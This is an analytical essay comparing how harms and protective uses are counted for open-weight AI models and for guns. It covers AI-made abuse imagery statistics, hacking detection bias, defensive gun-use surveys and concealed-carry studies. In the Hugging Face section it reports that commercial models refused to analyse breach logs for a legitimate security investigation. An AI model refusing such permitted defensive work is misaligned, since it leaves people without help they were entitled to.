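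These are not counts of victims. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* points out that some creators make large sets of images of the same child. The IWF must also miss some AI-made images. According to its *Harm without limits* (2026), analysts can sometimes tell that an image is synthetic only because they recognize the child and know that the scene never happened.

Children's own reports come closer to a count of people harmed. Children sent the British service Report Remove 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about sexual images of themselves that they believed were at least partly fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves say*. Some of the increase may come from more children using the option to mark images as fake, which the service added in 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake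 sexual images involving children rise in the UK* adds that the figures include other kinds of image editing and don't show that AI made every image.

American figures show how badly a count can mislead when its categories are vague. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. These totals don't measure the growth of AI-made abuse images, though readers could easily take them that way. Amazon filed 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after scanning its AI training data for abuse material. It had told the center in 2024 that such reports would lack the detail needed for action, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. Only a little over 7,000 reports, about half a percent of the total, were in the category for users who had generated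 or possessed AI-made material.

The misunderstanding lasted for months. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* reported that nearly 80% of the "generative AI" reports from the first half of 2025 involved no AI-made abuse images. Stanford CIS, an internet law research center, traced the confusion to a single checkbox on the reporting form, which a company could tick for old photographs in training data, new synthetic images or a typed request that produced nothing.

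Even a perfect count of AI-made images would not show how many came from open models. An image file sometimes records which model made it, but offenders can remove this information. The IWF found 202 specially trained models on one dark-web forum in December 2025. Some such models are small add-ons that change how an existing model behaves, and people can run them offline on an ordinary computer. This is good evidence that downloadable models matter, but it doesn't show what share of AI-made images came from them. A researcher would also have to estimate what the same offenders would have made with older tools, such as the Telegram bot that Kapoor and colleagues described.

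### Fraud, hacking and the observation gap

Financial records of fraud usually don't show what software was used. A bank can log how much a customer lost to a caller who imitated their grandson, but the bank and the customer may not know whether the voice was synthetic. Even if it was, the caller might have deceived the customer without it, using a convincing story over a poor phone line.

For hacking, much of the public evidence comes from threat-intelligence reports, in which AI developers and security companies describe attacks they have investigated. These reports can show that a kind of misuse happens but not how often, because each company reports only what it noticed and chose to publish. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* warns that a rise in recorded attacks may reflect better detection. Suppose that attackers use AI in 500 attacks each year, and investigators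 recognize it in 20% of them one year and 40% the next. The recorded number doubles from 100 to 200 even though the actual number hasn't changed. If attackers instead learn to hide their use of AI, the recorded number can fall while the harm grows.

Open models also differ from closed ones in that their misuse is harder to detect. A closed model's developer can search its logs for suspicious requests and link them to an account, but nobody keeps such logs for a model that runs on an attacker's own computer. This difference could distort the record of incidents. In a hypothetical case, attackers use closed models in 300 attacks and open models in 700. If developers detect half of the attacks that use closed models, and investigators identify the open model in 2% of the rest, the record will contain 150 attacks with closed models and 14 with open ones. Closed models would then account for about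 91% of recorded incidents, although attackers used open models more than twice as often.

The record can also overstate the harm a model caused. People may blame a new open model for attacks that involved a closed one or no AI at all, as with the October hacks that followed GLM-5.3. Even when an open model is found on an offender's computer, the offender may have used it for something else. A closed developer's logs also include failed attempts. NCMEC's 2025 figures include more than 30,000 reports of users trying to generate abuse images. Where the service refused, the report shows that someone wanted the image and that the safeguard worked.

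The California studies relied on a state register of handgun buyers. Researchers can't copy that method for AI models because no register lists the people who run a downloaded model. A hosting site can count downloads but not users, since one person may download a model several times and share it with many others. Even with a register, reverse causation would remain a problem. Criminal groups that already plan many attacks have the most reason to adopt a new model, so comparing them with groups that don't use it would attribute to the model some attacks they would have carried out anyway.

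### What to record about each incident

Investigators could make incidents easier to compare by answering the same few questions about each one:

- Which model did the offender use, and which version? How do the investigators know? They need to be able to answer "unknown", or they will guess.
- Did the offender use a company's service or downloaded weights, and had anybody modified the model?
- What did the model contribute, and did the attempt succeed? A form should separate new images from old ones found in training data, and completed attacks from refused requests.
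- What else would have served? The answer should cover the other models and tools the offender could have used, and how much time or skill they would have required.
- How did the incident come to light? Without this, nobody can tell a rise in misuse from a rise in detection.

Investigators have to use judgment to answer the question about alternatives, and they can state their answer as a probability. Suppose attackers used a newly released model in ten hospital break-ins, and investigators think each had a 70% chance of happening without it. The best estimate is then that the release caused 10 × 0.3 = 3 of them. If investigators think the chance was 90%, the estimate falls to one.

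## Counting protective uses

Researchers rely on surveys to count defensive gun uses because police and hospital records don't include burglaries and shootings that were prevented. Decades of these surveys in the United States have produced estimates that differ by a factor of more than twenty.

### Three surveys

The best-known high figure, about 2.5 million defensive gun uses a year, comes from *Armed Resistance to Crime*, by the criminologists Kleck and Gertz (1995). In early 1993, their interviewers telephoned a random national sample and completed 4,977 anonymous interviews, a 61% response rate among eligible households where a person answered. They asked every adult they interviewed, gun owner or not, whether anyone in the household had in the past five years "used a gun, even if it was not fired, for self-protection" or to protect property. They then asked those who said yes up to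 19 questions about what had happened. Kleck and Gertz counted an incident only if the respondent had confronted a person, could name the crime they thought was being committed, and had at least mentioned the gun as a threat.

Kleck and Gertz put most trust in people's reports of their own defensive gun use over the previous twelve months. About 66 people, or 1.33% of the sample, reported such a use. Applied to the country's roughly 190 million adults, that rate gives a national estimate of 0.0133 × 190 million ≈ 2.5 million people. When Kleck and Gertz dropped the doubtful cases, the estimate fell to 2.2 million.

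The low figures come from the National Crime Victimization Survey, which the Census Bureau conducts for the Justice Department. Interviewers ask about self-protection only if a person first reports having been the victim of a crime, and the question doesn't mention guns. The National Research Council cites estimates based on this survey of about 65,000 defensive gun uses a year for the late 1980s and about 116,000 for the early 1990s.

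William English, a political economist at Georgetown University, used a third design in *2021 National Firearms Survey* (2022). He had a polling firm ask 54,244 adults online which of several recreational items they owned. In the main survey, the 16,708 who ticked "firearm" were asked whether they had ever "defended yourself or your property with a firearm", including occasions when they neither fired nor displayed it, and 31.1% said yes. From the number of times they reported, English calculated that living gun owners had used guns defensively about 50 million times. The average respondent was 48 and had been an adult for 30 years, which gives about 1.67 million uses a year (50 million ÷ 30).

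When Kleck and Gertz reviewed earlier surveys in 1995, they criticized both main features of this design. They thought a lifetime question could not give a rate for any particular period, and they called surveys that asked only gun owners the least useful. Nearly 40% of the defenders in their own sample did not report owning a gun. English cites that finding as a reason to think the true number may be as high as 2.8 million. But English's wording is looser. It doesn't exclude defenses against animals, and in 31% of the incidents the owner neither fired the gun nor showed it.

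English repeated the survey in the summer of 2026 with 51,398 adults, 16,688 of them gun owners. In *Brief of Amici Curiae*, a filing to the Supreme Court, English (2026) estimates 2.2 million uses a year. The new question also covers defense of family and household members, so the two waves don't establish a trend. American Rifleman's *A New Armed Citizen Survey That is Endlessly Fascinating—and Politically Incorrect* (2026), an article in a National Rifle Association magazine, reports that animals were the threat in 8.4% of incidents. Uses against people would therefore be nearer 2 million a year.

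The other result is that owners placed 45.8% of all their incidents within roughly the past five years. If English again divided a lifetime total by about 30 years, that total was around 66 million. On that basis, 45.8% of it over five years comes to 6 million uses a year, almost three times the published estimate. Owners may have forgotten most of their older incidents, or they may be overreporting recent ones. Either way, the assumption that uses are spread evenly over adult life looks wrong.

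### How a few false answers can swamp a survey

David Hemenway, a professor of health policy at Harvard, argued in 1997 that such a survey could be wildly wrong even if nearly everyone answered correctly. The argument comes from medicine, where screening healthy people for a rare disease produces mostly false alarms. The Harvard Injury Control Research Center's *Gun Threats and Self-Defense Gun Use* summarizes his argument.

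Suppose that 5 people in a sample of 5,000 really used a gun in self-defense last year. If 1.2% of the other 4,995 wrongly say they did, the survey will count about 60 false cases along with the 5 true ones, for a total 13 times the real number. Scaled up to 190 million adults, the estimate would be about 2.5 million when the truth was 190,000. Under these assumptions, Kleck and Gertz's survey would have found about as many cases as the 66 it reported.

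Concealment can't cancel the error, because only five people have anything to conceal. Even if all five kept quiet, the researchers would still find 60 cases. Philip Cook and Jens Ludwig, who ran a similar telephone survey in 1994, make this point in *Defensive Gun Uses*. The official crime survey mostly avoids this error, since it doesn't ask people who report no crime whether they used a gun. But it misses anyone who drove off an intruder and doesn't consider it a crime.

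In *The Illegitimacy of One-Sided Speculation*, Kleck and Gertz (1997) replied that Hemenway had considered errors in only one direction. They accepted that some people falsely report using a gun in self-defense, but thought that many more falsely deny it. In the early 1990s, most people who carried a gun in public were breaking the law, and 88% of the violent crimes in the 1992 official survey had happened away from the victim's home. A victim who mentioned using a gun would therefore often have been confessing to a crime, and to a federal employee who knew their name and address. Even in the anonymous telephone survey, respondents could hide a gun use just by saying no, but had to invent a long and consistent story on the spot to fake one.

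Drug tests can show how accurately people report their own illegal acts. In a study of 114 people under arrest, hair analysis showed that 85 had used cocaine, and 61 of them had denied it. None of the 29 who tested negative claimed to have used it.

This is good evidence that people conceal things but weak evidence that they seldom invent them. If 1.2% of people falsely said yes, we would expect only about 0.35 false reports among 29 people, so finding none is no surprise. In another study that Kleck and Gertz cite, one person out of 86 (about 1.2%) reported cocaine use that the hair test did not confirm. Also, few people would boast to a stranger about using cocaine, whereas some might be proud of having chased off a burglar.

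A respondent can give a false yes by misdating a real event. Someone who scared off a prowler 14 months ago can answer all 19 questions honestly and get only the date wrong. When Census researchers interviewed victims of crimes known to have happened 13 or 14 months earlier, the victims reported 21% of those crimes as having happened in the past twelve months. Kleck and Gertz calculated that correcting for errors of this size would reduce their estimate only to 2.1 million, and they expected that respondents forgetting real defensive uses would lower the estimate by more than misdating raised it.

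One equation accounts for both kinds of error. Let *p* be the true share of adults who used a gun, *s* the share of those users who admit it, and *f* the share of everyone else who wrongly says yes. The share of the sample that says yes is then *m* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*. Solving for *p* gives *p* = (*m* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*). The table applies this formula to Kleck and Gertz's result of 1.33%.

| Non-users who wrongly say yes | True uses if every user admits it | True uses if half of users conceal it |
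|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 million | 5.1 million |
| 0.2% | 2.2 million | 4.3 million |
| 0.6% | 1.4 million | 2.8 million |
| 1.2% | 250,000 | 510,000 |

(The table assumes one use per person, as Kleck and Gertz did for the one-year figure.)

Kleck and Gertz thought the true values were toward the upper right of the table. In their example, 96 people in 5,000 had used a gun, half of them concealed it, and ten others falsely claimed a use. That would give 58 reported uses, 48 true and ten false, instead of 66. With 18 false reports, the total is 66 and the true rate is about 45% higher than the measured one. Hemenway's preferred numbers are toward the bottom of the table. The two positions differ by about one percentage point in how often people give a wrong answer, which nobody has measured for this question.

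A larger sample wouldn't help, because the number of false answers would grow with it. Repeating the survey doesn't help much either. Kleck and Gertz point out that Cook and Ludwig's data gave an estimate of 2.45 million on the most comparable measure, nearly identical to their own. That makes a chance result unlikely, but surveys with similar questions tend to share the same errors, and Cook and Ludwig themselves concluded that the estimates were much too high.

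Hemenway's arithmetic is a weaker objection to English's 2021 survey, because an error rate of 1% or 2% can't explain why 31% of gun owners said yes. The survey's broad definition and choice of respondents matter more. In *A Critique of Findings on Gun Ownership, Use, and Imagined Use* (2025), Hemenway's colleague Deborah Azrael and other researchers judge that the survey does not provide a reliable estimate of annual uses.

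### Checks against other records

Researchers can't settle the matter from the surveys alone, so they have checked the estimates against other facts. The best-known check uses the number of wounded criminals. In Kleck and Gertz's survey, 8.3% of defenders believed they had wounded or killed the offender. Applied to 2.5 million uses, that would be about 207,000 people shot by defenders each year. Cook and Ludwig's survey implied about 132,000, roughly the number of people hospitals admitted with gunshot injuries that year. Almost all of those patients had been shot in criminal assaults, suicide attempts or accidents.

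Kleck and Gertz answered that they had never published the 207,000 figure and had warned against such calculations. The figure rests on 17 respondents, and interviewers did not ask them how they knew they had hit anyone. Kleck and Gertz also argued that wounded criminals avoid hospitals because doctors have to report gunshot wounds to the police.

Seventeen cases is a small number, but sampling error alone doesn't explain why the estimate is so high. The survey might easily have found ten cases instead, which would still imply about 120,000 people shot. Kleck and Gertz offer a better explanation when they suspect that some defenders wrongly believed they had hit someone. Defenders claimed a hit in 53% of the incidents in which they shot at someone, compared with 37% for police officers. A man who wrongly thinks he hit a burglar may still have driven the burglar away, but if respondents get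 such a memorable detail wrong, their other answers deserve less trust too.

Some outside evidence, however, makes it hard to believe that defensive uses almost never happen. In a 1982 survey of prisoners in ten states, 34% said that an armed victim had at some time scared them off, shot at them, wounded them or captured them. The survey does not give a yearly rate of defensive uses.

English checks the 2026 sample against other polls. Its gun ownership rate of 32.7% is close to Pew's 32% and Gallup's 34%, which suggests that the sample is representative. But a 1% error rate would barely affect an estimate of something a third of people do, so this agreement doesn't show that answers about rarer events are accurate. According to flyingpenguin's blog post *2026 National Firearms Survey of AR-15 Hunters Who Don’t Exist*, the survey implies that 36 million Americans hunt each year, far more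 than the federal government's count of 14 million.

RAND's reviewers concluded in 2018 that the estimate of 2.5 million defensive gun uses a year was not plausible and that the estimate of 116,000 was almost certainly too low. The evidence doesn't narrow the range much further, so if a researcher uses a single number to estimate guns' net effect, the result depends mostly on which number they choose.

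### Uses and harms averted

Even an exact count of defensive uses would not show how much harm guns prevented. Kleck and Gertz did not try to judge whether the uses in their survey were lawful or right. When two men quarrel and one pulls a gun, each may sincerely describe himself as the victim, but only the one with the gun will be counted as a defensive user. Kleck and Gertz think such cases were rare in their sample, because only 11% of incidents involved a male defender and no crime other than assault. But of the defenders who were threatened or attacked, 15% said they had been the first to threaten or use force.

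Other uses were unnecessary. A prowler who runs when the porch light comes on would have run whether or not the homeowner was holding a shotgun. When defenders were asked whether someone would have died if they had not used a gun, 40% answered "probably not" or "almost certainly not", and 15.7% said that someone almost certainly would have. If that 15.7% were all right, guns saved up to 400,000 lives a year, compared with 38,323 gun deaths of every kind in 1991. Kleck and Gertz said it was impossible to know how many of these beliefs were correct, but argued that if even a tenth were, guns would save more lives than they take. No survey can establish whether a tenth were correct, because the defenders could not see what would have happened without the gun.

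Sometimes a gun helped, but something else would have worked as well, such as a locked door or a call to the police. The relevant evidence compares victims who used guns with victims who did something else. Kleck and Gertz cite several studies in which victims who resisted with a gun or another weapon were hurt less often than those who resisted unarmed or did not resist. The groups may have differed in other ways, since a victim who had time to fetch a gun may also have had time to get away. Kleck and Gertz believe that the comparison instead understates the benefit of using a gun, because 53% of the defenders in their survey faced more than one offender, compared with about 24% of victims of violent crime in general.

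A hypothetical example shows how much these distinctions can matter. Suppose that of 1,000 reported defensive uses, 100 were really aggressive, 350 were against people who would have left anyway, and 300 were in situations where another defense would have worked equally well. The gun then made a protective difference in the remaining 250. If 200 of those prevented a theft and 50 prevented an injury, the harm averted is 200 thefts and 50 injuries, minus whatever harm the 100 aggressive uses caused. The public would learn very little of this from a report of "1,000 defensive gun uses."

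### The Hugging Face case

The most often cited protective use of an open-weight model is Hugging Face's analysis of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face used AI models to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. The commercial models it tried first refused because the logs were full of real attack material and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the stolen credentials in the logs left the company's systems.

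Retellings soon credited the open model with more than it had done. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, writes that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to detect and respond to the breach, and Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, also says the company used it for detection. Hugging Face says that a monitoring system that uses language models detected the breach, but it doesn't name a model in that system and mentions GLM-5.2 only for the analysis that followed.

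How much harm that analysis prevented depends on what the company would have done without it. Working through the logs by hand would have taken staff days. That delay could have led to serious further harm if the intruder still had access. If staff had already shut the intruder out, the delay would mainly have taken up their time and postponed the warning to customers whose data was at risk. The published account doesn't give the order of events in enough detail to tell whether the intruder still had access.

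Hugging Face might also have used another open model. Zhipu had released GLM-5.2 only in mid-June, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out around the time of the attack. If another model would have worked, releasing GLM-5.2 made little difference, even if having some open model mattered a lot. Under a ban on Chinese models, Hugging Face could still have tried an American open model or done the work by hand, though perhaps less well. Sherman therefore overstates the effect of a ban in concluding that it would have left the company with only the American services that had refused.

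The most important alternative for the dispute over open weights is vetted access, in which a developer verifies a customer's identity and then relaxes the safeguards on its closed model for that customer's security work. If Hugging Face had held such access, it might have finished the analysis just as quickly. But it would have needed approval before the attack, because a company under attack has little time to apply, and the approval would have had to cover live attack material. It would also have had to send its logs, which contained working credentials, to an outside firm. Vetted access could remove the first two obstacles, but avoiding the third requires a model that runs on the company's own computers.

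People with a stake drew different lessons. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, told Forlini that such models allow this work "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, concluded that American developers should stop restricting tasks that Chinese models perform freely. They could do that by loosening safeguards on closed models, without publishing weights. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready.

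### Counting repairs

One case can't show how often open models protect anyone. A survey of companies would have the same problem Hemenway described. If five firms in 5,000 had really stopped a serious intrusion with an open model in the past year, and 1.2% of the rest wrongly said they had, the survey would again count 65. Firms that sell security products would have an extra reason to say yes.

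Developers usually keep dated records of the software flaws they repair, so researchers could count these repairs instead of relying on people's memories. A total of flaws found with AI, however, would have much the same weakness as a total of protective gun uses. Some reported flaws aren't real, some are in code that nobody runs, and some would have been found by somebody else within weeks. Even a real flaw stays dangerous until the software's owner repairs it and users install the repair.

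A useful record would therefore start with flaws that the software's maintainers have confirmed. For each flaw, it would list when it was found, which model was used, whether the model ran on the finder's own computers, when the flaw was repaired, and how many users had installed the repair before the first known attack. If a model only sped up the work, investigators should note how long the same staff normally take. They should then estimate how much harm the time saved prevented. This depends on when the time was saved, since six hours may protect thousands of people if an intruder is copying patient files but nobody if the staff are writing the final report.

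The hardest entry to estimate is the chance that attackers would otherwise have found and used the flaw first. Researchers could estimate it roughly by having two teams search the same program separately. If the second team finds 30 of the first team's 100 flaws, a searcher of similar skill has roughly a 30% chance of finding any given one of those 100. This is only a starting point, because attackers may search different programs or use different tools.

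That chance also has to be what it would have been without the release. Suppose defenders use a new open model to find and repair 200 flaws before anyone attacks. Without the model, attackers would have exploited 5% of those flaws, or ten, so the benefit of the release is ten prevented attacks. If the model had been released and defenders had done nothing, attackers would have used it to exploit 60%, or 120. The repairs prevented 120 attacks by that comparison, but 110 of them were possible only because of the release.

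The estimate must also count attacks that exploit the remaining 300 flaws. If the model let attackers exploit 30 of these that they would otherwise have missed, the release caused a net increase of 30 − 10 = 20 attacks, even though defenders used the model to make 200 repairs. If defenders had repaired 450 flaws in time, and the same percentages held, the release would have prevented about 22 attacks and caused five.

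## Estimating the effect of concealed-carry laws

Studies of carry laws compare a state's total crime with an estimate of what it would have been without the law, rather than counting the assaults that concealed guns cause or prevent.

At the start of the 1980s, five American states gave residents a right to carry concealed guns, according to *More Guns, Same Amount of Crime?*, a brief for the Manhattan Institute think tank (VerBruggen 2022). Eight more adopted such laws in that decade, 18 in the 1990s and eight in the 2000s. In most other states, officials could refuse a permit at their discretion. Comparing states as they changed their laws ought to reveal any large effect of carry laws, in either direction.

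### Lott and Mustard's comparison

Difference-in-differences estimates a law's effect by comparing the change in crime in states that adopt it with the change in states that don't. A before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute any nationwide fall in crime to the law. Comparing crime levels in states with and without the law would wrongly attribute to it the low crime of rural states, which were quicker to adopt. Comparing changes avoids both errors. Suppose murder falls by 10% in a state that adopts the law and by 5% in a state that doesn't. The estimated effect is then a fall of about 5%. This assumes that murder in the first state would also have fallen by 5% without the law. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption, and much of the dispute over carry laws has been about whether it holds.

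Lott and Mustard applied the method to 3,054 counties from 1977 to 1992, a period in which ten states adopted right-to-carry laws. They ran an equation of this form for each type of crime:

ln(*crime rate*) = *county effect* + *year effect* + *β* × *controls* + *δ* × *law* + *error*

The county effect is a constant for each county that accounts for lasting differences, such as those between Miami and a farming district. The year effect accounts for rises and falls in crime that all counties share. The controls include arrest rates, income, population density and the age, sex and race of residents. The law variable is 1 when a right-to-carry law is in force and 0 otherwise. Because the equation uses the logarithm of the crime rate, *δ* is roughly the proportional change in the crime rate, so −0.05 means the law cut crime by about 5%.

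The laws appeared to cut murder by about 8%, aggravated assault by 7% and rape by 5%. Lott and Mustard calculated that if the remaining states had adopted them by 1992, the laws would have prevented about 1,500 murders, 4,000 rapes, 11,000 robberies and 60,000 aggravated assaults a year. Property crime appeared to rise by 2.7%, which they attributed to criminals switching to thefts where they were unlikely to meet the owner. In the 1996 working paper, they valued the reduction in violent crime at $6.6 billion a year and the extra property crime at $417 million. Murder accounted for $4.75 billion of the benefit, so the net figure depended mainly on the murder estimate.

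Lott and Mustard's case for deterrence depends on robbers not knowing who is armed, so that a few people with permits may protect many without them. They cited a survey of prisoners in which 56% said criminals would not attack a victim they knew to be armed. They also noted that residents were at home in only 13% of American burglaries, compared with almost half in Canada and Britain. As for misuse, Florida issued 221,443 licenses between October 1987 and April 1994, and its records showed only 18 gun crimes by license holders.

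If concealed-carry laws reduced violent crime, it should have fallen most in the most populous counties, where officials had usually been the strictest about permits and a state law would therefore change the most. The county data showed this pattern. Lott and Mustard pointed out that these counties were also the most likely to have had the law imposed on them by the rest of the state, which made it less likely that their own crime trends had brought the law about.

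If concealed-carry laws deter crime, robbery should have fallen the most, because robbers confront people in public more than other criminals do. The estimated fall was only about 2%. Ayres and Donohue (2002), in *Shooting Down the More Guns, Less Crime Hypothesis*, traced even this small fall to a coding error. Lott's data counted the law from the year after passage in Florida and Georgia but from the year of passage everywhere else, and the effect on robbery disappeared when Ayres and Donohue corrected the dates. Lott and Mustard had argued that robbery was a poor test because the FBI's category includes bank robberies, where armed guards are already present.

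### Florida, crack and the choice of years

Black and Nagin (1998), in *Do Right-to-Carry Laws Deter Violent Crime?*, reanalyzed the data for counties with at least 100,000 people. According to *Right-to-Carry Laws*, a chapter in the National Research Council's review, murder fell by 9% in the adopting states as a group, but by only 1% when Black and Nagin left out Florida. Their separate estimates for each state ranged from a 37% fall in Montana to a 72% rise in West Virginia. Only Florida's fall (28%) and West Virginia's rise were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a result so large.

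In a reply reposted in *Nagin and Black*, Lott said that Nagin and Black had excluded about 86% of the country's counties before they dropped Florida, and that most of the original estimates held up anyway. But the murder estimate was 9% in the large counties and 8% in the full data, so excluding small counties can't explain why it disappeared. Lott could more reasonably object that removing the most favorable state weakens any average.

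Florida's data may have been misleading, however, because about 125,000 refugees, many of them young men, arrived there from Cuba in 1980 and 1981, and crime rose sharply. Lott argued that this effect had worn off before Florida passed its law in 1987. Ayres and Donohue answered that the spike would still raise the average for the years before the law. Suppose a state's murder rate is normally 10 but is 14 in three of the ten years before its law. The average before the law is 11.2, so a return to 10 looks like an 11% fall even if it happened years before the law passed.

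*Right-to-Carry Concealed Handguns and Violent Crime* (Kovandzic and Marvell, 2003) followed 58 Florida counties from 1980 to 2000, using the growth in the number of permits instead of just the date of the law. It found little evidence that more permits either raised or lowered violent crime.

The crack epidemic created a similar problem on a national scale. Crack drove up violence from the mid-1980s, mostly in big cities, and the states with those cities were generally reluctant to adopt carry laws. Violence there fell steeply in the 1990s. The invented murder rates below show how this distorts a comparison even when the law has no effect.

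| Murders per 100,000 people | 1984 | 1991 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that adopt a carry law in 1987 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| States that never adopt one | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Apparent effect of the law since 1984 | | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 − (−1) = +1 |

A researcher with data up to 1991 would conclude that the law prevented murders, but adding data up to 1999 would reverse that conclusion. The actual estimates changed similarly. Controlling only for state and year effects, Ayres and Donohue found that carry laws were associated with an 8.3% fall in murder in the data up to 1992. When they extended the data to 1999, the laws were associated with significant increases in eight of the nine crime categories, including a rise of almost 16% in robbery. Over the whole period, robbery fell by about a third in the 22 states that never adopted a carry law.

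Lott and Mustard tried to control for crack by adding cocaine prices to their equation, which increased the estimated fall in murder to about 10%. But they had no prices for 1988 and 1989, when several states changed their laws, and did not use the differences between cities. The price of cocaine is also a weak measure of how violently local dealers fought over customers.

The results also depended on the control variables. Lott and Mustard had included the population shares of 36 groups defined by age, sex and race. When Ayres and Donohue analyzed state data up to 1999 without these controls, they found statistically significant increases in crime after adoption in all eight categories other than murder. When they added all 36, five of the eight increases became decreases, most of them not statistically significant, and the estimated rise in auto theft shrank from 24.1% to 4.5%.

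Many of the 36 demographic shares move together so closely that the regression could not separate their effects. Its estimates implied that raising the population share of black males aged 30 to 39 by one percentage point would nearly double violent crime, while the same increase for those aged 40 to 49 would cut it by 60%. Lott defended controlling for every demographic factor as a way to avoid accidentally omitting one that matters. That aim is sensible, but the 36 shares seemed to be acting as a proxy for each state's own time trend, which researchers can control for directly.

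The number of counties also made the estimates look more precise than they were. Each law applied to a whole state (except in Pennsylvania, which exempted Philadelphia), so the estimates were based on only about ten changes of law, however many counties the study included. If a drug war breaks out across a state, crime rises in many of its counties at once. County effects are constant over time, so they can't account for a shock that arrives in a particular year, though Lott and Mustard thought they dealt with this problem. When Ayres and Donohue allowed for crime rates in the same state's counties moving together, the statistical significance of the results dropped dramatically.

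Lott also acknowledged that states tended to adopt carry laws while their crime was rising. If crime would have returned to normal anyway, the estimated effect of the law includes a fall it didn't cause. To correct for this, Lott predicted which states would adopt a law and used the prediction in place of actual adoption. This method works only if the predictors affect crime solely through the law, but Lott's predictors included the crime rate itself. Ayres and Donohue reconstructed the analysis and estimated that the laws reduced violent crime by 61%, but by only about 9% once they removed crime levels from the predictors. When they used mainly voting patterns as predictors, they again found large falls in murder and robbery in data up to 1992, but no significant effect on any crime after extending the data to 1997.

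Ayres and Donohue estimated the laws' effects separately for nine crimes in each of 24 jurisdictions. Of the 216 estimates, 68 were significant increases and 27 were significant decreases. They argued that the overall averages had looked more favorable to the laws because early adopters such as Florida and Georgia, where murder fell, contributed many more years of data after the law than states that adopted in the mid-1990s. However, counting estimates this way gives a small state the same weight as Texas, and violent crime fell significantly in both Texas and Florida. They estimated a modest net cost of around half a billion dollars a year across all the adopting jurisdictions.

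Moody and Marvell replied in 2008 that Ayres and Donohue had found harm only because they stopped counting after five years. In one of Ayres and Donohue's models, adopting the law raises violent crime by 6.7% at once and then lowers it by two percentage points a year, so the average effect is a 0.7% rise over the first five years but a 0.3% fall over the first six. Moody and Marvell argued that states keep these laws for much longer than five years, so the eventual fall matters more. Ayres and Donohue had already pointed out that a late fall could simply reflect which states were left in the sample, because only the early adopters had many years of data after the law.

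### The 2004 review and Wilson's dissent

The National Research Council committee released its review in 2004, between those two papers. It first tried to reproduce Lott's figures. The original data had been lost, so the committee used Lott's reconstruction and found a 7.3% fall in murder, close to the published 7.7%. It then applied the same equation to a newer version of the data, also supplied by Lott, for the same years. The estimated fall in murder grew to 9%, but the estimated fall in violent crime shrank from 4.9% to 1.8% and was no longer statistically significant, and the estimate for robbery changed from a decrease to an increase.

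The committee found it "impossible to draw strong conclusions" about what the laws had caused, because small changes to the equation altered the results, the results did not persist when researchers added data from later years, and some estimates were very imprecise. It did not endorse the critics' estimates over Lott's, and it acknowledged that several independent researchers had obtained results like Lott's.

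James Q. Wilson, a political scientist on the committee, dissented. He thought the evidence did suggest that carry laws helped to reduce murder, and pointed out that even some of Ayres and Donohue's results showed a downward shift in the murder trend. Wilson wrote that the best evidence was that the laws "impose no costs but may confer benefits". In the National Academies' *Committee Response to Wilson’s Dissent*, the other members stressed that they disagreed with him only about homicide. In a response posted by the law professor Eugene Volokh, Lott called the dissent very unusual because only two of the previous 236 reports had included one.

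Wilson was right that Lott's finding on murder was his most consistent, at least in the data up to 1992. But with data up to 1997, the 7.7% fall in murder that Ayres and Donohue estimated disappeared when they allowed each state its own trend. Wilson's claim that the laws did no harm is also too strong. If the estimates were too imprecise to show that the laws prevented other violent crimes, they couldn't rule out that the laws caused some.

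### Building a comparison state

States without carry laws may be poor matches for states with them. To address this, synthetic control compares each adopting state with a weighted mix of non-adopting states, chosen so that the mix's crime rate and other characteristics were similar to the adopting state's before the law. The mix's crime rate after that point is an estimate of what the adopting state's rate would have been without the law.

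*Right-to-Carry Laws and Violent Crime* (Donohue, Aneja and Weber, 2019) used this method with data up to 2014. Its comparison for Texas was nearly 60% California, about a third Wisconsin and a tenth Nebraska. With weights rounded to 60%, 30% and 10%, and hypothetical later violent crime rates of 700, 280 and 300 in these states, the comparison rate would be 0.6 × 700 + 0.3 × 280 + 0.1 × 300 = 534. If the rate in Texas were 560, the estimated effect would be a rise of 26, or about 5%. Across the adopting states, the paper found that violent crime was 13–15% higher ten years after adoption than in the comparison mixes.

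VerBruggen points out that such mixes do not always seem like good matches. A mix of states can predict Texas's crime rate without resembling Texas, but only if whatever pushed crime up or down in both keeps affecting them in the same way. Crime fell especially steeply in California in the 1990s. If that came from the end of the crack epidemic or from changes in policing that Texas did not share, the method would wrongly attribute the difference to the Texas law.

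Two replies changed the analysis in defensible ways and found no significant increase. Moody and Marvell objected to weighting states by population because a few large states then dominate the result. English, who ran the National Firearms Survey, agreed and argued that the question was how the laws affect states. RAND's researchers have defended weighting, arguing that without it a death in Wyoming counts nearly 100 times as much as a death in California. The disagreement is partly about what to estimate, since one side wants the effect on the average state and the other the effect on the average resident.

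English also replaced the date of the law with the share of residents who had permits, and found no effect on violent crime. The permit share is a better measure of how much a law changes who carries guns, but English had to estimate it for more than half of the state-years in which a law was in force. It could also miss part of the effect, since criminals and police officers may respond to the law itself, regardless of how many people have permits.

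### When states adopt at different times

In recent years, economists have found a flaw in the standard regression used in this research since Lott and Mustard. The flaw appears when states adopt a law at different times and the law's effect changes over time. In the invented example below, the law only ever increases crime.

| Crime rate | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A (law from period 2) | 50 | 52 | 56 |
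| State B (law from period 3) | 50 | 50 | 52 |
| State C (no law) | 50 | 50 | 50 |

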